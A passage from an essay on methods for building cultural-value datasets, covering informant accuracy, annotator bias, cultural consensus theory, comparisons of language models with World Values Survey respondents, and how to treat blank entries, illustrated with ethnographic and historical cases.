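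The most useful reassessment for a coder comes from Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel of the National University of Samoa, who also commented on the article. They think Mead's data on girls' sexual experience were probably accurate, but that she was wrong to say Samoan society accepted it. They say Freeman was equally wrong to insist that people behaved as Samoan values required. On the Ethnographic Atlas scale, a coder would probably classify Mead's account as "freely permitted" and Freeman's as "insistence on virginity". Meleisea and Schoeffel's reading is closest to the intermediate code, "prohibited but weakly censured and not infrequent". Much of the argument over who had lied to whom was therefore about the difference between norm and practice.

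They add that Samoans who know of the dispute mostly prefer Freeman's version, because families have linked their honour to daughters' virginity for well over a century. A developer who asked Samoan annotators about premarital sex would probably hear a similar account. Their answers would be good evidence of the norm but not of what people do.

### How far reports match behaviour

The Samoan interviews took place 60 years after the event. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviews studies with much shorter gaps, in which researchers could check what people said against records or direct observation.

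| What people reported | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which members of a group they contacted most, by teletype | Logs of their messages | The most frequent contact was in their top four 52% of the time |
| Sick leave, by staff who had taken some | Employer's records | 74 of 228 correct |
| Sick leave, by staff who had taken none | Employer's records | 192 of 205 correct |
| Signing a petition just over a year earlier | The petition | 56% of signers said they had signed |
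| Voting, by people who had neither registered nor voted | Official records | 217 of 736 said they had voted |
| Who was taking care of them, by children | Trained observers | Just under 50% agreement |
| Whether they were taking care of another child | Trained observers | About 80% agreement |

Three of the reviewers had run seven experiments on communication, in groups that included radio amateurs, office staff and a student fraternity. People could recall or predict less than half of their contacts. Those who kept records were no more accurate than those who didn't, and neither age nor sex explained who was more accurate.

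Bernard and colleagues conclude that on average "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way". This is a rough summary, because the studies counted errors in different ways. The error rate also depended heavily on the question. Community leaders in rural Mexico agreed on when their village got electricity, which was public knowledge, and they were right. They agreed very little on what percentage of people there usually ate eggs, which nobody had a reason to track.

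The mistakes often lean in one direction. Of 1,417 people who had registered and voted, 27 (about 2%) said they had not voted, while 29% of those who had done neither said they had voted. Scottish Gaelic speakers overstated how often they spoke Gaelic to their spouses and children. The anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder attribute such errors to the way memory works, arguing that people asked about particular events tend to report what usually goes together, or what ought to, instead of recalling each occasion.

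If this is right, informants' reports are better evidence for a column of norms than for a column of practices. An informant who says that everyone in the village attends funerals may be wrong about last month's funeral and still be right that people expect one another to attend. But stated rules can be a poor guide to what people will do. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere drove across the United States with a Chinese couple. All 184 restaurants they visited served them, and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether these places would accept Chinese guests, 92% of the replies were "no".

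An informant and an observer can disagree without either being wrong. *Concordance between ethnographer and folk perspectives*, a study of children's caretaking, distinguishes agreement between the two perspectives from the accuracy of a report. A girl may feel responsible for her little brother while their mother sits nearby, but an observer may record the mother as in charge. For a dataset of norms, the girl's answer may be more informative.

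Agreement between informants does not show that they are right, either. In one experiment, people leaving restaurants described what the staff had been wearing. They agreed much more about the waiters than about the waitresses, although none of the restaurants had any waiters. They were evidently describing what waiters usually wear. This is a problem for any method that estimates correct answers from patterns of agreement, such as the one in *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986).

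Errors that follow a pattern can be studied. *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy* (Freeman, Romney and Freeman 1987; neither is Derek Freeman) used principles of memory to predict which mistakes informants would make, and its data strongly supported the predictions. Raoul Naroll had applied a similar idea to ethnographers 25 years earlier.

### What ethnographers add or leave out

Two ethnographers can study the same people and report different things. On the Pacific island of Chuuk, Ward Goodenough found that 71% of couples lived with the wife's family, and John Fischer found 58%. Some anthropologists took this as a sign that fieldwork is subjective. The chapter in Bernard and Gravlee argues that the two men were there at different times, and that a coder would have recorded living with the wife's family as the main pattern from either report. A coarse code can therefore stay the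 same even when the reported percentages differ this much.

Naroll wanted to know whether such differences followed from the conditions of fieldwork. *Data Quality Control and Library Research on Political Parties* (Janda, 1970) describes how Naroll examined ethnographies of 37 societies for signs of stress, including accusations of witchcraft. Ethnographers who had stayed longer reported witchcraft more often. But Naroll found no evidence that professional social scientists were more trustworthy than missionaries, although anthropologists might have expected missionaries to see witchcraft differently.

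Other researchers tested for bias from the ethnographer's sex, training and knowledge of the language. The chapter in Bernard and Gravlee reports that hardly any found that such a trait explained a correlation between two customs. A possible exception is *Data Quality and Modes of Marriage* (Schaefer and Evascu, 1976), which found that one of the Ethnographic Atlas's categories was linked to such traits.

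These mostly negative results are reassuring about correlations, but less so about individual codes. If male ethnographers heard less about childbirth than female ones did, many codes on childbirth could be wrong without producing a false correlation with, say, farming. Such errors matter more in a value dataset than in a cross-cultural study, because people use the dataset's individual entries.

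### Naroll's data quality control

Naroll borrowed the idea from factories, where inspectors test samples of the product to see whether something is wrong with the process. His method doesn't require anyone to know the truth about a particular society. It works like this:

1. Record the conditions behind each report. Naroll used six: whether the ethnographer described specific cases, took part in daily life, stayed a long time and knew the language, what role the ethnographer had among the people, and how explicit the report was.
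2. Test whether any of these conditions predicts the codes.
3. If one does, work out whether it could have produced the finding. To create a false correlation between two customs, a condition normally has to affect the reporting of both.
4. Repeat the analysis among reports made under similar conditions, or control for the condition statistically.

The evidence on memory is a good reason to add the delay between an event and its report to Naroll's list as a separate item.

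Differences in how long ethnographers stay could create a false correlation between witchcraft and family feuds, both of which people may hide from visitors. Suppose ethnographers made long visits to 100 societies and reported witchcraft in 80 of them and feuds in 80. In another 100 societies, they made short visits and reported each in only 20. Even if the two are unconnected within each group of societies, they will be correlated across all 200, because long visits led to more reports of both.

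| | Both reported | Only witchcraft | Only feuds | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long visits | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Short visits | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| All societies | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 |

In the combined table, ethnographers report feuds in 68% of the societies with witchcraft and 32% of those without it. The correlation is 0.36, which would look highly significant with 200 societies, but it disappears when the researcher looks at long and short visits separately.

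Naroll found that ethnographers who made shorter visits reported fewer witchcraft beliefs. They may have missed some beliefs, but Naroll recognised another explanation. Ethnographers may make shorter visits to more complex societies, and those societies may have fewer witchcraft beliefs to report. A researcher could compare long and short visits among societies of similar complexity. If the difference remained, underreporting would become more likely.

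Finding a bias also doesn't show which reports are correct. Janda, who adapted the method to political parties, imagines 25 passages about one party, where 15 say that members pay dues and 10 say they don't. If the split follows the writers' positions, with academics on one side and former party officials on the other, the researcher still has to decide whom to believe. Janda would probably trust the officials on dues. One might trust them less on whether the party was corrupt.

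The main objection to the method is that its measures are rough. A year in a village and a year in the district capital both count as a year's stay. Counting documents can also mislead when one author wrote many of them. In Janda's files on Guinea, more than a year of fieldwork was the most common entry, at 10 of 34 documents, mainly because of one prolific author. Most of the writers had apparently spent little time there.

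The chapter in Bernard and Gravlee also objects to the extra work, since coders have to record many conditions that probably don't matter. It recommends coding the quality of the evidence for each variable instead. For the frequency of polygyny, a household census would get the highest grade, "the typical married man has only one wife" a middle grade, and a statement that men hope for several wives the lowest. Random errors weaken correlations, so a real relationship should become stronger when the researcher drops the low-grade codes. This method takes less work, because the coder is already reading the passage, and it addresses the problem more directly. But it would not detect exact figures that an ethnographer collected from the wrong people, so Naroll's conditions remain useful where there is a plausible reason to think they affected the data.

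### Who the annotators are

AI developers face the same questions when they recruit people to represent a country. In their review, AlKhamissi and colleagues identify recurring faults, including treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture. Two of the tests they examine, CulturalBench and BLEnD, cover knowledge tied to a country or region, so the people who supply and check the answers act as informants.

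People wrote the questions for CulturalBench, and other annotators verified them independently. AlKhamissi and colleagues still include it among the tests that lean towards Western, urban internet users. Annotators can catch a writer's mistakes by checking the questions, but not a view they share with the writer.

Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, and 90% of city dwellers but only 40% of rural people accept a certain norm, so 65% accept it nationally. A developer shows the norm to five annotators and keeps it if at least four agree. If all five live in cities, the norm passes about 92% of the time. If they are a random sample of the whole country, it passes about 43% of the time. A dataset built with only urban annotators would probably present the norm as a national consensus, even though most rural people reject it. A developer who discards every item that fails the test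 also discards the evidence that people differ.

The number of annotators a dataset needs depends on how varied the group is and what the dataset is meant to measure. Schuster, Wutich and colleagues, in *Ethnographic methods in cross-cultural research*, recommend at least 16 interviews per site to find the main themes in what people say. They base this on studies of fairly similar people talking about a narrow topic, and warn that a more varied group may need many more. Sixteen interviews may show that a norm exists, but they give a poor estimate of how many people hold it.

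Schuster and colleagues also stress that researchers must choose participants in a similar way at every site. If a developer finds Britons through an online work platform and Ethiopians through a university's contacts, a difference between their answers may come from nationality, education or how they joined. The interview format also matters, and privacy doesn't always make people more open. Group interviews seem to draw out more sensitive information about health, while individual interviews tend to work better for sensitive environmental topics.

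An annotator who reports what people in Kenya consider polite can be wrong, and how long she has lived there matters. If she instead scores a model's reply by her own preference, as participants did in PRISM, she isn't describing Kenya, so she can't be wrong about it. But a developer who uses her scores to represent Kenyans still has to ask whether she resembles them. Her birthplace alone doesn't show that, since someone born in Nairobi may have grown up in London.

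### A Naroll-style test for annotators

Most of Naroll's conditions have a close equivalent for annotators.

| Condition of fieldwork | What to record about an annotator |
|---|---|
| Length of stay | Years lived in the country, and year of leaving |
| Knowledge of the language | Whether the item is in the annotator's first language |
| Taking part in daily life | Whether the annotator has attended such an event |
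| Role among the people | Region, religion, occupation and method of recruitment |
| Specific cases | Whether the annotator gave an example |
| Explicit report | Whether the annotator knew the answer or guessed |

Age and sex are easy to collect, but they did not predict accuracy in the experiments on communication, so bias may go undetected in a dataset that records little else. The last two rows apply to each answer, not each person, and are closer to the quality codes that the chapter in Bernard and Gravlee recommends. They may also be the most useful, because many annotators will be guessing when they answer a question about what other families eat, which resembles the one about eggs in Mexico.

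To run the test, a developer compares people who answered the same questions about the same country. Suppose there are 300 questions, each asking annotators to choose between an older and a newer custom, and each has answers from three annotators who live in the country and two who have emigrated. The emigrants choose the older custom 70% of the time and the residents 58%. With 600 answers from emigrants and 900 from residents, the margin of error on the 12-point difference would seem to be about 5 points.

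That calculation treats every answer as independent. If only four emigrants and six residents took part, each person gave 150 answers, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, as related societies do. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05, the formula used for Galton's problem reduces the emigrants' 600 answers to about 71 independent ones and the residents' 900 to about 107. The margin of error grows to about 14 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Janda's prolific author in Guinea caused a similar problem. Recruiting twenty more people to answer fifty questions each would help more than asking the same ten people another hundred each.

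If the difference held up in a larger group, the developer would still have to interpret it. The emigrants might remember customs that have since changed. Or the residents might all come from the capital, where people dropped the older custom long before people elsewhere did. Comparing emigrants and residents from the same region would help separate these explanations, but that is possible only if the dataset records region.

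The test also requires the developer to keep individual answers, each with an anonymous number for the person who gave it. But a profile that lists a person's religion, small town and occupation may identify someone who gave an unpopular answer. A developer can publish broad categories, such as "left more than ten years ago", and run the finer comparisons privately. Annotators who trust that arrangement may also be more willing to say what they think.

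## Estimating what a group agrees on

Well-chosen annotators who answer carefully will still disagree, and a developer has to decide which answer to record for the group. Taking the most common answer gives every annotator equal weight, whether they have seen one wedding or organised fifty. Cultural consensus theory, a statistical model that Romney and colleagues published in 1986, uses only the informants' answers to estimate how much each informant knows, then uses those estimates to work out the answers the group shares.

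Romney and colleagues explain the idea with tennis. People who play will mostly give the same answers to questions about the game because they know the answers, while people who don't play have to guess, and their guesses will vary. An informant who often agrees with the others therefore probably knows more. The anthropologist James Boster had found evidence for this among the Aguaruna of Peru, whom he asked to name the manioc plants in their gardens. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he tested them again.

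### From matches to competence

The model makes three assumptions:

1. **One answer key.** Each question has a single correct answer that applies to every informant. "Correct" means what the culture holds, whether or not it is true.
2. **Independent answers.** Once the key is fixed, one informant's answer tells you nothing more about another's. People agree only because each of them knows some of the key.
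3. **Constant competence.** Each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question, so all the questions are equally hard.

An informant's competence, *D*, is the probability of knowing an answer without guessing. Suppose informants *i* and *j* answer a true/false question, and each tosses a mental coin when they don't know. They both know the answer with probability *DᵢDⱼ*, and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess agrees with the other person's answer half the time. The chance of a match is therefore

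*m* = *DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*)/2.

Two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 both know the answer 40% of the time. They match by luck in half of the other 60%, so *m* is 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7.

A researcher has to work back from the observed matches to the competences. Rearranging gives *DᵢDⱼ* = 2*m* − 1, which is the match rate corrected for guessing. One pair gives only the product of two unknowns, but three informants give three products. Suppose A and B match on 70% of questions, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 65%. The corrected rates are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence, 0.64, so A's competence is 0.8. B's is then 0.5 and C's is 0.6.

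Real data have sampling error, and with more informants there are more equations than unknowns, so Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis to find the competences that best fit all the pairs at once.

They tested this on 41 students who took a true/false quiz of 40 general-knowledge questions. The competences estimated from matches had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. Even four of the students, two strong and two weak, gave usable estimates:

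| Student | Estimated from matches among the four | Calculated from the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

### From competence to an answer key

The next step weights each answer by the competence of the person who gave it. An informant with competence *D* answers a true/false question correctly with probability (1 + *D*)/2, including lucky guesses. If the odds on "true" start out even, each "true" answer multiplies them by (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*) and each "false" answer divides them by that factor, where *D* is the competence of the informant who gave that answer.

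Suppose two informants with a competence of 0.9 say "true" and three with a competence of 0.2 say "false". Each "true" answer multiplies the odds on "true" by 19, for a combined factor of 361. Each "false" answer divides the odds by 1.5, for a combined factor of about 3.4. The odds on "true" are therefore about 107 to 1, even though most of the informants said "false".

Weighting the four students' answers this way gave the right result for 37 of the 40 quiz questions. The three errors were on questions where the students split two against two. With all 41 students, the method got one question wrong because most of them believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and the method cannot correct a mistake that most people share.

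Romney and colleagues also calculated the smallest number of informants that would settle a given share of true/false questions. This part of their table covers two levels of confidence in each answer:

| Share of questions settled | 95% confidence, competence 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 99% confidence, competence 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 85% | 11 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
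| 90% | 13 | 9 | 6 | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| 95% | 17 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 99% | 29 | 19 | 10 | Well over 30 | 20 | 13 |

At a competence of 0.8, 12 informants are enough even for the strictest standard in the full table, 99% of questions at 99.9% confidence. These numbers are so low because the model is used only to identify a group's shared answer, on the assumption that one exists. They don't apply to estimating what share of a population holds a view, which takes far more people.

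### Testing for a single answer key

If the assumptions hold, differences in competence explain the whole pattern of agreement apart from sampling error. Factor analysis can check this by breaking the table of corrected matches into patterns, called factors. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement that factor accounts for. The data pass if the first eigenvalue is several times the second (the usual threshold is three) and every informant has a positive loading on the first factor. This loading is the estimate of the informant's competence, and a negative one would mean that the informant consistently gives wrong answers.

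Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews from a Guatemalan town, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with over 99.99% confidence. Seventeen of the 24 had said that polio was not contagious, which is medically wrong, but the key is meant to record what people in the town believe.

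A similar set of people also sorted the diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a distinction found in much of Latin America. This time the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 loadings were negative. The 12 people with positive loadings did not form a coherent group either. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold, so it would have been wrong to calculate a key.

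### Aunger's objections and the replies

Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, argues that the method can't find the one true description of a culture because there isn't one. His evidence comes from interviews that asked 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which foods they avoided. He repeatedly ran the analysis with changes such as leaving out the youngest people, choosing other questions or coding the answers differently. Each change produced a significantly different set of shared beliefs. Random samples from one ethnic group produced sets that differed from one another almost as much as sets from different groups did.

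Competence scores were also unstable, because they depended on whom the analysis compared a person with. In the Ituri, the high scorers weren't the people with the most schooling, the most central place in social networks or a recognised role as keepers of tradition.

Aunger also argues that agreement is poor evidence of culture. Beliefs about hot and cold foods go back to Hippocrates, and people learn them from one another, but studies keep finding little agreement on the details. Yet Americans asked to sort foods into hot and cold agreed as much as people who had grown up with such a system. The Americans had no such tradition and seem to have thought about spiciness and serving temperature. An analyst who knew nothing about the United States would have concluded that Americans share a traditional theory of hot and cold foods.

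He would define culture as whatever people learn from others, even if few people believe it, and would describe a group by the distribution of its members' beliefs. He still allows researchers to use a single value when no distribution is available or when they are studying norms, as long as they make clear how widely people share that value.

A. Kimball Romney replied in the same year. Horowitz (2009), in *A review of consensus analysis methods in consumer culture*, quotes him as saying that "precise, testable, and replicable knowledge" of this kind requires systematic data collection and the consensus model. Romney also used the Guatemalan data to show that competence varied with the number of children an informant had, so the model can help researchers study differences within a group. Aunger answered that this use compares each person with an idealised group instead of with other people.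 Horowitz thinks the estimates cover only the shared-knowledge part of culture, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as a summary of the whole culture.

This sensibly limits the claim and deals with the case of the Americans and their hot foods, since the model found agreement but can't show where it comes from. It doesn't deal with the unstable keys. Some of Aunger's variations are unfair to the method, because changing the questions or codes changes what is measured, and he admits that several of them broke its usual practice. Neighbouring groups in the Ituri may also avoid many of the same foods, which would make the differences between groups small and a weak standard for comparison. But random samples from the same group should give much the same key, and his did not. A dataset builder can guard against this by recalculating the key many times with randomly chosen annotators left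 out, and marking the items whose answer changes.

### When a minority view is not a mistake

The model assumes that an informant who gives an unusual answer didn't know the right one. This is reasonable for the name of a manioc plant, but a minority answer about whether divorce is justifiable may just be a different opinion.

The single-factor test doesn't reliably catch this. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 give the same answers to a true/false questionnaire, the other 20 share a different set of answers that departs from the first on a quarter of the questions, and nobody guesses. The corrected match rate is 1 within each subgroup and 0.5 between them. The first eigenvalue is then about six times the second and every loading is positive, so the data pass the test. The answer key follows the majority on every question, and the model gives the majority a competence of about 0.99 and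 the minority about 0.6. It therefore treats the minority as knowing only about 60% of the answers, even though their views are firm and consistent.

Romney and colleagues say that the questions must concern shared beliefs, not personal preferences, and that preference data require other kinds of models. Horowitz likewise advises researchers to ask about features of the outside world instead of informants' own opinions.

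The theory therefore suits norms much better than values. "Would people here disapprove if a guest kept his shoes on?" may well have a shared answer that some annotators know better than others, whereas the answer to "Is it wrong to keep your shoes on?" is each annotator's own judgement. Even a norm can fail the first assumption, if people in the valley follow one rule and people on the coast follow another.

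### Models as informants in the World Values Survey

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare language models with survey respondents on 146 World Values Survey questions in 12 domains. They studied five countries with little ethnic diversity, which they call single-culture (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands), and five they call multi-culture (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered for each country under six differently worded prompts, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country to compare with the human ones.

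Pothugunta and Lalor first put people and models into the same analysis to see how close each came to the joint consensus. People had the highest average competence in five domains, including well-being, migration and social trust, while some models scored higher than people in other domains. They warn that this doesn't mean those models know the culture better, since a program that always gave the most common answer would outscore most citizens.

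They then analysed people and models separately and compared the results in two ways. Consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match. The difference in variance is the share of variance that the first factor explains among the models minus the share it explains among people. A positive difference means the models agree with each other more than people do.

| Domain | Consistency, single-culture | Consistency, multi-culture | Difference in variance, single-culture | Difference in variance, multi-culture |
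|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Religious values | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.50 | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.31 | −0.03 |

On corruption, the models' answers were much the same as people's but varied less, a pattern Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models' answers were similar to one another but often differed from people's. On well-being in the single-culture countries, the models' answers varied much more than people's. Well-being was the only domain in which the difference in variance clearly depended on the type of country after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

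The prompts may explain part of the inflation. Respondents gave their own answers, while most prompts were about how someone from the country would answer. Sixty predictions of a typical German's answer should vary less than sixty Germans' own answers. A fairer comparison would have people predict their compatriots' answers too.

The well-being questions fit the theory badly. They cover how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe at home, in the past year. A family that had enough to eat is not more culturally competent than one that went hungry. People in Japan or the Netherlands may give similar answers because few of them have been hungry lately, so their agreement is weak evidence about their values.

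Pothugunta and Lalor also depart from the formal model at several points, which changes what their numbers mean:

- **Correlations replace matches.** The survey uses graded scales, so they correlate each pair of respondents' answers across the questions. Someone who answers 1, 2, 1, 2 correlates perfectly with someone who answers 3, 4, 3, 4, although they never give the same answer. For someone who answers "never" to everything, a correlation can't be calculated at all.
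- **Competence is a relative score.** They take the absolute value of each loading and divide it by the 99th percentile. The result is no longer the probability of knowing an answer, and dropping the minus signs removes the warning that some people may follow a different key.
- **The key is a rounded average.** If half of a country answers 1 and half answers 10, the consensus comes out near the middle of the scale, where nobody is. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that this step is a rule of thumb.

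The rounding also makes consistency hard to compare between domains. The corruption questions have four possible answers and the science questions have ten, so two averages are more likely to round to the same number on corruption even if the models understand both subjects equally well. The poor result on well-being is more informative, because those questions also have four answers.

### Whether sixty runs are sixty informants

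Six prompts to one model don't give independent answers, because the model's errors will tend to appear in all six. If answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.8, the formula used for Galton's problem reduces 60 runs to 60/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 12 independent ones. Even 12 is too high, since five of the ten models are versions of Qwen and two are versions of Llama.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* shows that the single-factor test does little to detect this. For each of 20 countries, the 2026 study had two Qwen models each play four people from that country and choose sides in 310 moral dilemmas. All 40 panels passed, with the first eigenvalue typically more than 20 times the second, compared with about 5 times for the 41 students and their quiz. On average, the four personas were unanimous in about nine dilemmas out of ten. The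 test correctly ruled out the possibility that the personas were four unrelated caricatures, but it can't show whether they agreed because they shared a culture or because the same model played all four.

Models from different companies are less alike, though still far from independent. Arif and colleagues measured how far apart 75 countries lie in the internal representations of a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, and found that the three arrange the countries in much the same way. In each model, two countries from the same region are on average 19% to 28% closer than two from different regions. Some of this must be accurate, since neighbouring countries do resemble each other. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, ranked countries by how well each model did on them, and the rankings were nearly identical across models when the answers were open-ended. A developer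 who pools several models to fill a gap in the data for one country may therefore find that all of them are weak on that country.

How much this harms the study by Pothugunta and Lalor depends on how its results are used. If the question is how uniform current AI models are, their similarity is the finding, and there is no need to treat them as separate people. Using the models' consensus as evidence of what Peruvians believe is a problem, because the model of competence treats every shared error as shared knowledge.

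### Comparing the structure of 170 countries

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adapts the theory to examine which countries a model treats as similar, with countries taking the place of informants. The title comes from the argument in *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) that AI systems should be judged on how they handle cultural variation as well as on their factual knowledge of each culture.

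The fullest description is in *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries in nine domains and recorded the probability each model gave each possible answer. They used these probabilities to map how similar the countries were, and described the map with two numbers. Effective rank counts the distinct patterns in the map. The spectral gap ratio measures how far the countries agree, much as the single-factor test does for people.

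| Effective rank | Spectral gap ratio | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | A few patterns that nearly all countries share | House numbers |
| High | Low | Many patterns with little overlap | Currency |
| High | High | Many patterns, with clusters of similar countries | Food |
| Low | Low | A few patterns that divide countries into blocs | Religion |

All eight models put food in the same category as currency, which would mean that neighbouring countries have no more in common in their cooking than in their money. The researchers think that models learn national dishes as separate stereotypes and miss the ingredients that whole regions share. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closest to the human pattern, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

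The human evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. Eighty people, five from each of 16 regions, ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They placed national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency, and convenience foods near the common end. Such a ranking can show that the models exaggerate how much everyday food varies, but not whether cuisines form regional clusters, because nobody asked the raters which countries were alike. Data on ingredients or recipes would be a better check.

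The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts anything useful. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with simulated users, based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well on structure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Gemma did worse, although it had scored well on older tests of cultural facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations and ranked them much as the automatic judge had, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow. Six models from a few families are too few to establish a general relationship, and the study didn't include any large closed models.

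### Majority vote, weighting or the full distribution

A developer who collects annotators' answers has to decide what disagreement among them means. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators say that guests should bring a gift, and 25 say that they needn't. The country could have one shared rule, which half of the annotators know and the other half guess at, or a quarter of the population could have a different rule. Both situations can produce the same counts.

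| Method | What the dataset records | Where it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Bring a gift" | Easy items and equally informed annotators | Hides how divided the answers were |
| Consensus weighting | "Bring a gift", with a confidence level | Shared knowledge that some people have more of | Treats dissent as ignorance |
| Full distribution | 75% and 25% | Personal values and contested norms | Treats ignorance as dissent |

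The confidence level from consensus weighting can be misleadingly high. If 60 of 100 annotators say yes and everyone has a competence of 0.5, each of the 20 extra yes votes triples the odds that yes is the group's answer, bringing them to about 3.5 billion to one. But under the model's assumptions, the split should have been close to 75 to 25, so a 60 to 40 split suggests that the item doesn't belong with the others. Romney and colleagues advise against putting too much faith in the answer to any single item.

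Asking the same question again can help show whether people who disagreed were guessing or following a different rule. In the gift example, if all 25 people who said "no" were guessing, about half should switch the second time, while people following a different rule should mostly repeat their answer. A developer can also ask each annotator both what people in the area expect and what the annotator personally thinks. Consensus weighting is reasonable for the first question, but the second calls for a distribution of answers.

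Distributions can show differences that a single label would hide. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) asked people in nine countries what they consider important about their own culture, and recorded the share of answers in each of 11 categories. Architecture and physical spaces averaged 45%, so a majority label would probably have been "architecture" in nearly every country. The shares show that the French put unusual weight on food and communication, and Italians on art and performance.

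A model may fail to learn the distribution even when the dataset preserves it. In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary models trained on data from groups with conflicting values drifted towards a generic average that represented none of the groups well. Their remedy gives different groups partly separate parameters, which requires knowing which group each answer came from. This is another reason to keep individual answers, which also let a developer calculate any of the three kinds of label.

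## What a blank entry means

Keeping individual answers helps only where somebody gave one, and many cells in most value tables are empty. In the Ethnographic Atlas, 693 of 1,267 societies have no code for girls' premarital behaviour. "Freely permitted" is the code for 36% of the coded societies, but only 16% of all societies. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why the other cells are blank.

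### Four states of an entry

An entry for a norm can be in four states, which tables often reduce to two or three.

| State | What the sources contain | Example for a ban on premarital sex |
|---|---|---|
| Known present | A description of the norm | Parents punish daughters who have lovers |
| Known absent | A statement that people lack the norm | Nobody objects when unmarried couples sleep together |
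| Not mentioned | An account of the topic that leaves the norm out | A long chapter on courtship that never mentions a ban |
| Never asked | Nothing on the topic | A study of canoe building |

A long chapter on courtship that never mentions a ban is some evidence that there was none, because the author would probably have noted it. A study of canoe building is no evidence either way. Users can't tell these cases apart if the coder leaves both entries blank. Entering 0 for both also makes them look like known absences.

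Suppose the sources on 100 societies show that 30 have a norm and 10 lack it, and contain no information about the norm for the other 60. A researcher who drops those 60 gets a rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%, while one who counts them as lacking the norm gets 30%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 60 has the norm, to 90%, if they all do.

To narrow this range, the researcher needs to know how sources come to be silent. Let *r₁* be the chance that a source reports the norm in a society that has it, and *r₀* the chance that it reports the absence in a society that doesn't. If *N* of the 100 societies have the norm, then *r₁N* = 30 and *r₀*(100 − *N*) = 10. Each assumption about the sources gives a different answer:

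| Assumption | *r₁* | *r₀* | Societies with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources report every norm that exists | 100% | 14% | 30 |
| Sources report a norm twice as often as an absence | 50% | 25% | 60 |
| Sources report both equally often | 40% | 40% | 75 |
| Sources report every absence | 33% | 100% | 90 |

Dropping the blanks is therefore correct only if sources are as likely to report a norm's absence as its presence. Ethnographers seldom list customs that a people lacks, so for most norms the true rate is probably below 75%. The opposite may hold for norms that readers take for granted. An ethnographer might not bother to write that people disapprove of theft, but would mention it if they didn't. Coders also create blanks by overlooking some of what the sources contain.

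### Moralizing gods and large societies

The best-known dispute over blanks concerns the "big gods" hypothesis, that belief in gods who punish people for wronging one another helped strangers cooperate and so helped large societies form. If this is right, the beliefs should appear before societies grow large.

In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested this with Seshat, a database of historical polities. They coded 414 polities in 30 regions, spanning 10,000 years, and combined 51 variables, such as population and levels of government, into a complexity score from 0 to 1. They counted a polity as having moralizing gods if a high god enforced human morality, or if any supernatural force punished breaches of fairness, reciprocity or loyalty to the group.

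Twelve regions had complexity scores from both before and after the first recorded moralizing god. On average, complexity rose over five times faster before that point than after it. In ten of the regions, the gods appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6, which corresponds to a population of roughly one million. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods came after large societies and did not cause them. They acknowledged that earlier beliefs might have gone unrecorded, but thought this unlikely because people in nine of the twelve regions had been writing for an average of 400 years before the gods appeared.

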